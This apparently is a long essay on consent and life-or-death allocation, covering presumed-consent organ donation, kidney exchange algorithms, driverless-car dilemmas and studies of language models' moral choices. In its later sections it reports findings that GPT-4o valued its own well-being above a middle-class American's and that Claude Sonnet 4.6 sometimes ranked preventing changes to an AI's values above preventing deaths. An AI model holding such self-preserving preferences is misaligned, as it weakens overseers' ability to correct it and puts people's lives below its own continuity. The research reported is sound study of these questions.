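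The best-known evidence for presumed consent is a comparison of sign-up rates. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that nearly everyone in Austria counted as consenting, against 12 per cent of people in Germany, where donors had to opt in. The gap mostly reflects how few people fill in forms. In *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation* (2006), Alberto Abadie and Sébastien Gay studied actual donations in 22 countries and estimated that presumed consent laws raised donation by 25 to 30 per cent, after allowing for differences such as wealth and deaths from road accidents.

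Later studies were less favourable to presumed consent. Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries in 2019 and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under presumed consent and 15.4 elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Countries with presumed consent had far fewer living donors, at 4.8 per million compared with 15.7. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) used a more convincing method, following five countries that switched to presumed consent, and found no increase in deceased donation.

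Spain has had a presumed-consent law since 1979 and has one of the highest donation rates in the world, but its transplant officials mostly credit the trained coordinators they began placing in hospitals ten years later. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation fell from about two-thirds before the country adopted presumed consent in 2020 to about 60 per cent a few years later. The pandemic makes that fall hard to interpret, but the law clearly did not persuade families to treat silence as consent.

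Presumed consent can also provoke distrust. Brazil introduced it in 1998 and repealed it within the year, after many people rushed to register as non-donors and doctors refused to proceed without the family's consent. In Chile, donation fell by more than a quarter in the two years after a similar law took effect in 2010. These two cases show that widening the legal supply of donors does not always produce more organs.

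### Did distrust reduce donation?

The Kentucky case is a small test of the prediction that a scheme like Harris's lottery would frighten people away and so cause more deaths. Donate Life America counted an average of 170 removals a day from its national registry in the week after the story broke in September 2024, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023. This count is strong evidence that the reports frightened people, although it leaves out removals from state registries.

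The direct effect on donation must have been tiny. The week's removals come to about 1,200, or seven in every million registered donors. Each year 17,000 of the country's 340 million people become deceased donors, or about one in 20,000. At that rate, 100,000 removals would mean five fewer donors a year, and only if every family also refused. It would take 3.4 million removals to reduce the number of donors by 1 per cent.

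Distrust could do more damage at the bedside. If one in fifty of the families who would have agreed to donation refused instead, the country could lose up to 340 donors a year. Deceased donation did fall slightly in 2025, for the first time in a decade. The timing is consistent with distrust as a cause, but there are other possible explanations. Overdose deaths had dropped by about a quarter in 2024, which reduced the number of potential donors. Hospitals and OPOs may also have become quicker to stop doubtful cases. If so, part of the decline would be an improvement, because some of the missing donors would be patients who should never have reached the operating theatre.

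Despite the fall, the total number of transplants reached a record of more than 49,000 in 2025, though it might have been higher otherwise. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often families agreed to donation before and after September 2024, and how many potential donors there were.

The evidence that reports of abuse drive people away is therefore much stronger than the evidence that lives are lost as a result. Any loss of life it shows is also far smaller than a critic of the lottery needs, which on the earlier invented figures is 51,000 deaths a year in a country the size of the United States. A 1 per cent fall in deceased donors would mean about 400 fewer transplants. An open policy of killing people for their organs would surely cause far more fear than the reports from Kentucky did, but these figures don't show how much more.

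## Kidney exchange: maximising transplants among people who agree

In most of the real cases so far, the organs come from people who are dead or dying, so relatives or officials often speak for them. A healthy adult can donate one kidney, live with the other and speak for herself. But her kidney may not suit the person she wants to help, because their blood types are incompatible or the patient has antibodies against her tissue. In a kidney exchange between two such pairs, each donor gives to the other pair's patient. The surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed the idea in 1986. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues count 6,419 American kidney transplants from living donors in 2024. Of these, 23.4 per cent, or about 1,500, came through exchanges.

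A kidney exchange program tries to arrange as many transplants as possible, but only among people who have joined. Researchers can therefore estimate how many fewer transplants take place because consent is required.

### The optimisation

The program first works out which donors could give to which patients. It then looks for cycles, in which every pair receives a kidney from one pair and gives one to another. It also looks for chains, which begin with an altruistic donor who has no patient of their own. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (2026) describes the task as finding the largest collection of cycles and chains that do not overlap, with limits on their length. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give the standard formula:

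$$\max \sum_{c} w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\}$$

Here *c* stands for each permitted cycle or chain, and *x* is 1 if the program chooses it and 0 if not. The weight *w* is the total value of the transplants in that cycle or chain. If every transplant has a value of 1, the program maximises the number of transplants. The constraint limits each pair to taking part once, since nobody can give more than one kidney.

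The formula includes only people who have agreed to join, so it contains no plan that uses anybody else. A donor in a pair agrees to give only if their own patient gets a kidney, and every completed cycle meets that condition.

### What one refusal costs

Suppose four pairs have joined. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle. Pair 2 cannot do both, so the program picks the cycle, which gives three transplants. If donor 3 refuses, the cycle is no longer possible, and the program picks the swap between pairs 1 and 2 instead. Requiring consent therefore reduces the number of transplants from three to two.

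The refusal reduces the total by only one transplant, but it changes the outcome for three patients. Patients 3 and 4 lose their chance of a kidney and patient 1 gains a chance, while patient 2 gets a kidney either way. The number of transplants lost also depends on who else has joined. If another pair could take pair 3's place, none would be lost, and if pairs 1 and 2 could not swap, all three would be. A program that merely subtracted a penalty for overriding a refusal would select donor 3 for forced surgery whenever that penalty was less than one transplant.

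The British scheme might give up the third transplant even if nobody refused. Its rules, in NHS Blood and Transplant's (NHSBT) *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), prioritise the number of two-way exchanges over the total number of transplants. A three-way cycle counts towards the first aim only if two of its pairs could also swap by themselves. In the example, the scheme would therefore choose pairs 1 and 2 unless pair 2 could also swap directly with pair 3 or pair 4.

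This order presumably exists because a cycle fails if any pair drops out. If each pair has the same independent probability *q* of reaching surgery, the three-way cycle yields 3*q*³ transplants on average and the swap yields 2*q*², so the cycle yields more whenever *q* is above two-thirds. NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of the transplants the program identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead, which implies a *q* of roughly 0.84 to 0.89. On these assumptions the British order results in fewer transplants, though a swap is also easier to arrange because it needs four operations instead of six.

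### How exchanges protect a refusal

A donor can withdraw at any time before surgery. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* notes that European legal instruments protect this right even though using it may harm the matched patient. In Britain, the Human Tissue Authority (HTA) checks that nobody has offered the donor a reward. HTA (2026) says every donor can speak freely to someone outside the transplant unit, who confirms that the wish to donate is free from pressure. British donors also decide in advance what should happen if surgeons remove the kidney but cannot implant it in the intended patient. They can let another patient have it, take it back or give it to research.

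Potential donors may find it harder to refuse a sick relative than a doctor. American hospitals must let them withdraw confidentially, and transplant teams often offer a medical excuse, such as telling the family only that the donor is unsuitable. This misleads the patient, even if the words are vague enough to be true. It is probably justified, because a donor who would have to tell a dying brother that he had refused may not feel able to refuse.

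Operating on all the donors in a cycle at once protects the patients, because nobody can benefit first and refuse later. Suppose the operations in the three-way cycle happen one at a time. Donor 4 gives a kidney to patient 2, and donor 2 then refuses to give one to patient 3. Donor 3 no longer has a reason to take part, so patient 4 gets nothing although donor 4 has already lost a kidney. The members of Singer's voluntary lottery could not avoid this problem the same way, because they enjoyed years of protection before the computer drew anyone's number.

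NHSBT prefers simultaneous surgery but allows gaps between operations, normally of up to 14 days, if everyone involved consents after hearing the risks. If a patient's donor gives a kidney but the patient receives none in return, the patient gets priority for a later kidney but isn't guaranteed one soon.

Donors' freedom to back out can reduce the number of matches even when no donor does so. Most exchanges limit cycles to two to four pairs because hospitals cannot easily run more operations at once. If donors could not back out, hospitals could spread longer cycles over several weeks and might find more matches.

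### How often donors back out

Chains can be longer than cycles because the altruistic donor goes first and each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the patients further along still have their own donors and can try again. Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Chains and Reneging*, reviewed all 1,748 transplants that the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, arranged from 2008 to May 2016. Some of its chains relied on bridge donors, who give a kidney more than a day after their own patient receives one. Twenty of the 344 chains broke (5.8 per cent), as did one of the 78 cycles.

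Only six of 407 bridge donors (1.5 per cent) chose not to proceed. Eight other chains broke because a bridge donor developed a medical problem or became pregnant, and four because the recipient's surgeon declined the kidney. An earlier simulation had overestimated refusals, assuming that 5 per cent of waiting bridge donors would back out each month and predicting that refusals would break about a third of chains within two years.

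Cowan and colleagues counted a withdrawal as a refusal only if the donor gave no persuasive medical reason, so a private medical excuse could have hidden some refusals. Even if all eight medical cases were refusals, the rate would rise only to 3.4 per cent.

The refusals also prevented few transplants. The average chain produced 4.6 transplants. If each of the six refusals had prevented that many, the total loss would be about 28, or 1.6 per cent of the transplants the registry arranged. The true loss was probably smaller, because broken chains were no shorter on average than the others and the patients further along could join new ones. Everyone caught in a broken chain eventually received a kidney, usually within six months of rejoining the program. To achieve this, the registry directs new chains towards patients whose donors have already given a kidney, even when another plan would produce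 more transplants.

The British kidney exchange scheme, whose participants are volunteers, produced 810 transplants from April 2021 to March 2025. About half of the 1,309 registered patients received one. The proportion was 72 per cent for patients with blood type A whose donors were type O, but only 31 per cent for type O patients with type A donors. Of the 96 patients whose antibodies reacted to virtually every donor, three received a kidney.

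In 2024/25, according to NHSBT's *Kidney Activity*, exchanges between pairs led to 125 transplants. Another 60 people gave a kidney to a stranger. Thirty-six gave directly to someone on the waiting list, and the other 24 started chains that led to transplants for 39 patients in the scheme and 24 on the list. Each chain led to an average of 2.6 transplants, compared with one for a direct gift. British chains end with a kidney for the waiting list, so the list still receives a kidney when an altruistic donor starts a chain instead of giving to it directly.

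### Letting a survey break ties

Several plans often produce the same number of transplants, and the program has to choose between them. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the public could help decide. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about patients a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age received the most mentions as a fact to consider, with 80, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour received 53 and general health 44.

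A second group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and whether they had had skin cancer. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight patients. The researchers turned the 8,092 answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

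where *p* is a patient's score.

| Patient's age | Rarely drank, no other illness | Rarely drank, past skin cancer | Drank heavily, no other illness | Drank heavily, past skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| 70 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 60 per cent of people would choose an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drank.

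The program used these scores only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the highest-scoring plan that achieved it. Suppose patient 1 in the four-pair example has a score of 1 and patients 3 and 4 have 0.003 each. A program that chose the plan with the highest total score would pick the swap, which treats patient 1 but yields one fewer transplant. Respondents had only compared one patient with one other, so their answers could not justify that choice.

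In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary program and the one with scores both found kidneys for about 62 per cent of pairs. But the program with scores matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the results were almost the same.

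A survey like this can show which tie-breaking rules people find acceptable, and a public body could reasonably use a better survey as evidence. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their own scores. They say their respondents may not represent the public, and that patients, donors and medical experts should be involved in any real decision. The drinking penalty shows why such caution matters, because respondents marked patients down for a single line about drinks per day. The British scheme breaks ties mainly by how long patients have waited. A patient gets 100 points for two earlier matching runs, more than for all the other factors together, and drinking does not count.

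No survey could authorise operating on donor 3. Even if all 289 respondents thought patient 4 deserved a kidney, that would be a reason to rank patient 4 highly, but donor 3 would still not have agreed to give one. Patients with low scores have not agreed to their ranking either, though they can leave the exchange and take their donors with them. Being able to leave gives some protection to patients whose donors have type O blood, because many people can receive those donors' kidneys, but it gives little to patients whose donors are compatible with hardly anyone.

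### Family pressure and the limits of volunteering

Exchanges can also make it harder to refuse. A reluctant brother with the wrong blood type could once truthfully say he was unable to help, but in an exchange he can help by giving to a stranger. He may also know that several other families are depending on him. People can also face pressure not to donate. One of the six American donors who withdrew did so partly because of pressure from a spouse. *Barriers to the donation of living kidneys for kidney transplantation*, a Korean study, records 39 cases in which a potential donor's parents, spouse or other guardian did not consent.

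Some people avoid refusing openly. *Strategies to increase living kidney donation* found that about three-quarters of potential donors never gave a kidney, mostly for medical or practical reasons, but some lost interest and stopped making appointments. An independent interview can help only those who reach it, and someone who has decided to please their family may give the interviewer the answers the family wants. A signed form and a private conversation are good evidence of consent, but they cannot prove that a donor felt free to refuse.

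The number of volunteers limits transplants more than refusals do. In 2024/25, 306 people died on the British kidney list. In the United States in 2024, 3,743 people left the list because they died and another 4,901 because they became too sick for a transplant. The American registry may have lost 28 transplants because volunteers changed their minds, but that figure doesn't include the transplants lost by relying on volunteers in the first place.

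Harris's Y and Z would have a stronger case for a kidney lottery than for the original one, because only roughly one to three in 10,000 kidney donors die from the operation. If the American government had forced one healthy person to give a kidney for each of those 8,644 patients, between one and three donors would probably have died. The donors would also have had a slightly higher risk of kidney failure later, and many of the patients might have been beyond help. But if transplants had saved even one patient in ten, the government would have saved more than 800 people.

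Opponents of this scheme therefore cannot rely on the argument that it is wrong to kill one person to save others, since most of the donors would live. They have to argue that people may refuse to give up part of their bodies even when they would survive and somebody else will die without it. This is harder to defend than opposition to Harris's lottery, but hospitals already act on it whenever they let a compatible relative refuse to donate.

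## Driverless cars and language models that choose between lives

Unlike a kidney exchange, which chooses only among people who have joined it, a driverless car may have to choose between its passengers and people in the street who never agreed to take part. Suppose the brakes of a driverless taxi fail with one passenger inside and ten pedestrians ahead, and the car can miss them only by driving into a wall. A car programmed to serve its user would protect the passenger. One programmed to serve its owner would do whatever costs the taxi company least, which depends on courts and insurers. One programmed to count everyone affected equally would hit the wall. Its designers could instead survey the public, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidneys, and program the car to do what most people prefer.

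*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers should align agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, with users' well-being and society's norms as well as with what users and developers intend. It doesn't settle which should take priority when these conflict. The article also suggests, as a starting point, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule would bar a program from operating on Thomson's young man, but it is of little use in the taxi case, because the law seldom specifies which of two people a driver should hit.

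### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys that asked 1,928 Americans about cases like the taxi. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, about 23 per cent approved.

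People were much less keen to ride in such a car. In another survey, participants imagined travelling with a relative and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy different driverless cars. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths and 50 for one that prioritised its passengers' safety. A later survey asked about a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

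Answers about imaginary cars are weak evidence of what people would actually buy, but even a small reluctance could matter. Take a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, where driverless cars that protect their passengers would reduce the number to 100 if everyone used them. Cars that minimised deaths would reduce it to 90. If a fraction *f* of drivers accepted the second kind and the rest kept their old cars, the number of deaths would be

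$$1000(1-f) + 90f = 1000 - 910f$$

This is below 100 only if *f* is above 0.989. A law requiring the second kind would therefore increase deaths even if it deterred only slightly more than one driver in a hundred. Bonnefon and colleagues warned of this effect, which is similar to how people's fear of hospitals could cancel the gain from Harris's lottery. A regulator who cared only about the number of survivors might have to let manufacturers sell cars programmed to protect their owners first.

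A buyer who knowingly chooses a car that may sacrifice her has consented in advance, though she cannot withdraw that consent in the half-second before a crash. Her children in the back have not consented, and neither has a taxi passenger who never saw the settings. If the car protects its passengers by swerving onto the pavement, the buyer's consent does not cover the person standing there.

### Thirty-nine million answers

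The Moral Machine website collected opinions about such crashes on a much larger scale. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), analysed 39.6 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car with failed brakes and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve. The possible victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some were pets, and some were crossing against a red light.

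Visitors most strongly favoured people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than for an old one. Visitors also tended to spare high-status people, such as executives, over homeless people. The visitors had chosen to take part, and young men were overrepresented among them, so the totals do not represent any country's population.

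Harris attacked the project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), arguing that discovering the public's preferences gives no one a moral licence to program cars with them. Even if millions of strangers would choose to save an executive over a homeless man, the homeless man has not agreed to be hit. The preference for saving the young also varied between regions, so a car that followed local opinion would give an 80-year-old less protection in some countries than in others.

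Awad and colleagues claimed less than this criticism suggests. They wrote that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but that people will not buy the cars or accept them on the road unless they find the rules tolerable. This is a good reason to survey people's preferences, but not to adopt those preferences as rules.

The website's design also affected its results. Visitors had to choose a victim and could not say that age or status should make no difference. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most people given that option wanted cars to treat the possible victims equally. The original answers show whom visitors would spare if forced to discriminate, but many of them would apparently prefer a car that did not discriminate.

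### Germany's rule against offsetting victims

In June 2017, a year before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It adds that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another," but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." It also forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who do not.

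The commission's ban on offsetting victims follows the judgment on hijacked aircraft, so its permission to reduce injuries is surprising. The commission explains the difference by when the choice is made. A pilot who fires a missile knows which people he is about to kill, while a programmer who writes a general rule does not know whom it will harm. If the rule lowers the risk to every road user equally, then before anyone can identify its eventual victims, it is in their interest too. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but may injure a few people nobody can name in advance. It admitted that its members had not fully agreed and called for more study.

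This is the kind of hypothetical consent that Harris's lottery relies on, and it has a similar weakness because road users don't all face the same risks. Someone who never travels by car gains nothing from a rule that protects passengers, and a rule that favours larger groups is worse for people who usually walk alone. The commission's condition that everyone's risk must fall equally would therefore exclude many rules that reduce the total number of injuries.

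The lottery would also violate the last part of Rule 9, because a healthy person at home did nothing to create the danger to patients with organ failure. Under this constraint, a car may brake in a way that injures fewer of the people already in danger, but it may not mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save two passengers.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted some of these ideas. It gives human life priority over property and animals, and it forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not state whether the car may consider how many lives are at stake.

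### Language models and the last kidney

A carmaker can inspect a rule that its engineers wrote. Language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing, also produce answers about who should live, but nobody wrote a rule for those answers. Researchers have to ask a model many questions and infer which people the answers tend to favour.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. In one experiment, the models chose between two patients in 14 scenarios that varied their age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model went through the set 60 times. The models usually agreed with the human majority when one patient was simply younger or drank less, but some preferred the patient with fewer dependants.

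The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, while between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers differed from its own usual choice in the scenario. If many hospitals consulted the same model, they would get the same contestable judgement almost every time, whereas a group of doctors would at least notice that they disagreed.

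The researchers then gave the models Freedman's 28 pairs of patients. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever else was wrong with them, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

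Training moved the models closer to public opinion. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy. A simple decision tree trained on the same data was just as accurate, so a hospital that wanted to copy public preferences would not need a language model. After training with the coin included, the models did choose it, but mostly in cases where people had not.

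In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce found a very different result. They tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning before answering. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one of them had damaged his health by heavy drinking, smoking or taking drugs. On a five-point scale of how responsible he was for his behaviour, people averaged 4.42 and the models 4.43. But 68 per cent of people then gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 25 per cent of answers from models that did not reason first and 9 per cent from those that did. Most models chose at random. On a seven-point scale of how unfair it is to decide by past behaviour, they averaged 5.6 and people 3.9.

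The models were also much less likely to pass over a patient for a kidney if he could not have known the risks, whereas this hardly affected people's answers. Without the reasoning mode, the models gave the kidney to the other patient 37 per cent of the time when the first had known the risks and 13 per cent of the time when he had no access to the information.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the design of their scenarios. The two patients differed only in their past behaviour, which had equal medical effects, so blame was the only basis for choosing between them. Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" made no difference. Their explanation is plausible, but the models were also newer, which may have affected the results.

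It also means that a program that maximised survivors would have faced a tie, and could have chosen at random without lowering the expected number of survivors. The experiment shows that most of these models won't give a patient lower priority for drinking. To find out how much weight they give to equal chances, researchers would have to test a case in which one patient has a better chance of survival, as Ines had over Karl.

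### What a model would trade for a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such trade-offs directly. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, A or B. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, so that the gap between two utilities predicted how often the model would choose one outcome over the other. A single set of utilities fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

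To compare lives in different countries, they varied the number *N* of people saved and fitted a curve for each country *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

GPT-4o assigned one Japanese life the same utility as about ten American lives. It also assigned higher utility to its own well-being than to the well-being of a middle-class American.

The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive. If two countries have the same slope *a*, one life in the first is worth

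$$e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$$

lives in the second. With *a* equal to 1, a gap of 2.3 between the constants gives a rate of ten to one, but half that gap gives only about three to one. The curve also doesn't describe a program that maximises survival. It values saving 1,000 people instead of 100 no more than saving 100 instead of ten, though the first choice saves 900 more people and the second only 90.

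Critics have focused on the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries, using GPT-4o and a rating scale. The model again favoured some countries when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries when that was added as a fifth point. The Moral Machine had the same problem when it asked people to choose between lives.

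The neutral answers do not prove that the model values all lives equally, because developers train models to give acceptable answers to such questions. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A model with no preference would pick each country about half the time when forced to choose, and GPT-4o did not. It has some consistent tendency, but no one understands that tendency nearly well enough to justify a ratio of ten to one.

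The ratio also depends on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one death below preventing changes to an AI's values for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

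These preferences might matter little if they never affected a model's actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices by seven recent models, but, as its title suggests, such preferences may not motivate the models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from decisions with uncertain results, and the inferred preferences described the models' actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. A hospital worried about how a model would allocate ventilators should therefore test it on that task.

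### Whom to save, and whom one may harm

Mazeika asks which outcome is better, not what anyone may do to bring it about. A model's exchange rates therefore don't show whether it would harm a person without their consent, and neither do its choices between two patients who both want a kidney.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models two trolley cases, one about diverting the trolley with a lever and one about pushing a man off a footbridge. Himmelreich asked each question 100 times in each of several wordings. The table gives the percentage of answers that endorsed killing one person to save the others.

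| Model | Lever, "Should I?" | Lever, "Is it permissible?" | Footbridge, "Should I?" | Footbridge, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 94 | 97 | 43 | 9 |

These "Should I?" questions described the scene in full. When Himmelreich merely named the trolley problem, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14 per cent of the time, mostly because it refused or avoided the question. The same wording had produced a figure of 30 per cent nine days earlier. GPT-4o-mini's answers deserve little weight, since it still answered yes to the lever question when Himmelreich reversed what yes and no meant.

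All four models approved of diverting the trolley, but they differed widely on whether to push the man off the footbridge. The two that reason before answering, o3-mini and o3, were more willing to push him when the question described the scene. A developer who tested only the diversion case would have missed this difference. All four models are now old, so the percentages matter less than how much the answers varied.

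*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) also found that most models distinguished between redirecting a threat and using lethal force on an unwilling person. The paper attributes this pattern to what models learn from human writing, perhaps strengthened by safety training. But the footbridge case changes several things at once, because the man is unwilling, the agent uses his body to stop the trolley, and someone has to push him. To isolate consent, researchers would need a version in which he offers to jump and asks for help. If a model objected equally to both versions, it would be objecting to the killing or the push, not to overriding his consent.

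Researchers rarely seem to vary consent in this way. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) varied whether a victim had given some prior consent, but asked models to judge the victim's moral character. No model rated the victim's character lower for having consented, and models declined to answer more often when there had been no consent. This suggests that consent affects models' responses, but not that they would respect a person's refusal when overriding it would save more lives. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds a short phrase about the lives an act would save to an otherwise unchanged dilemma. Researchers could test the effect of a refusal by adding it in the same way.

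There is more evidence about instrumental harm, which means harming someone to bring about a greater good. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people accept it, separately from impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reproduces the scale's statements that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is a necessary means of helping several others, and that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. The separation matters because a person can agree with the second statement and still deny that a hospital may take the kidney from someone who refuses.

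In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models released in 2023 and 2024. Ordinary people averaged 3.31 out of 7 for instrumental harm and 3.65 for impartial beneficence. Eleven models answered consistently enough about instrumental harm to be scored, and nine of them scored significantly lower than people. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.53. Most models endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did, though the larger ones were closer to the human average.

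Marraffini and colleagues concluded that this pattern fits no established moral theory. But it broadly resembles Kamm's view that constraints take priority over the greater good. It might also just reflect training that discourages models from agreeing with any sentence about harming the innocent.

Models can become more accepting of harm after discussing a case with each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had six models rate moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each case for six rounds. In cases of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in cases such as pulling a lever. Human groups shift in the same direction because they pay more attention to results, but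 some of the model groups instead gave less weight to moral rules. If a hospital tested one copy of a model and then installed a committee of copies, the test would not show how the committee would judge.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models' priorities on medical questions also changed with who was deciding. Models favoured the patient's autonomy if the question presented the decision as the patient's own, the patient's welfare if clinicians were deciding, and fairness to everyone if a committee was. A model may therefore give the same patient's refusal less weight if a committee asks than if the patient asks.

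*PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics, found that models often put autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical result. It treats this as a lack of balance and reports that further training on medical material makes models better at promoting patients' welfare. That may be an improvement when a model has been too cautious to recommend a treatment. But medical ethics requires putting autonomy first when a capable adult has refused treatment, so the training could make the model worse in those cases.

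### What developers tell their models to do

Developers try to settle some of these questions in writing. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces its passages on avoiding harm. According to the constitution, Claude should benefit the world as well as the people it works for. When their wishes conflict with the well-being of others, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect everyone else. Under the constitution, harm that Claude causes directly is generally worse than harm it makes easier for others to cause.

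The passage lists consent as one factor among several, and its example is a user who wants information that could harm only that user. Consent therefore gives Claude a reason to allow a risk, but the passage doesn't prohibit Claude from acting on someone else without their consent.

The constitution contains a few absolute limits, which it calls hard constraints. They include never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties and never assisting an attempt to kill or disempower a large part of humanity. Claude is supposed to exclude such actions before weighing anything else, and to hold firm even against an argument it cannot answer. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, because they forbid Claude to assist an attack with biological weapons but do not require it to do whatever would prevent the most attacks. Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act.

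Killing one patient to save five is not on that list. Under the constitution, Claude has a very strong default in favour of norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, and should treat a conclusion that conflicts with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This should protect Thomson's young man in practice, but in an allocation program it would be closer to a very large penalty than to a constraint.

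OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, relies more on a chain of command. The company's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. Nobody can override certain rules, including bans on helping with genocide, torture, forced labour or weapons of mass destruction. The assistant is also not supposed to try to benefit humanity directly unless somebody instructs it to. This guards against a model deciding by itself to maximise survival, but gives less protection if a health ministry instructs it to do so. In that case, the bans on assisting serious harm would have to protect anyone the plan would sacrifice.

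Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025. They mainly cover what the company will build rather than how a model should answer. They commit Google to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to respecting widely accepted principles of human rights. The earlier version listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and technology that violated human rights. The new version has no such list, so more depends on how the company weighs benefits and risks.

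## An AI that maximises human survival or total welfare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each give their models several instructions and limits. A simpler design would give a very capable AI a single goal, such as keeping people alive or maximising total welfare, and let it choose how to achieve that goal. Most people would call these good goals, but the problems come from giving the AI only one.

### How people become carriers of a quantity

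The liver score can only put patients in order, and a kidney exchange program can only choose among volunteers. A very capable AI could consider any plan it was able to carry out, including plans for policing, farming and its own protection. It would predict what each plan leads to, work out a score

$$S = \sum_i q_i$$

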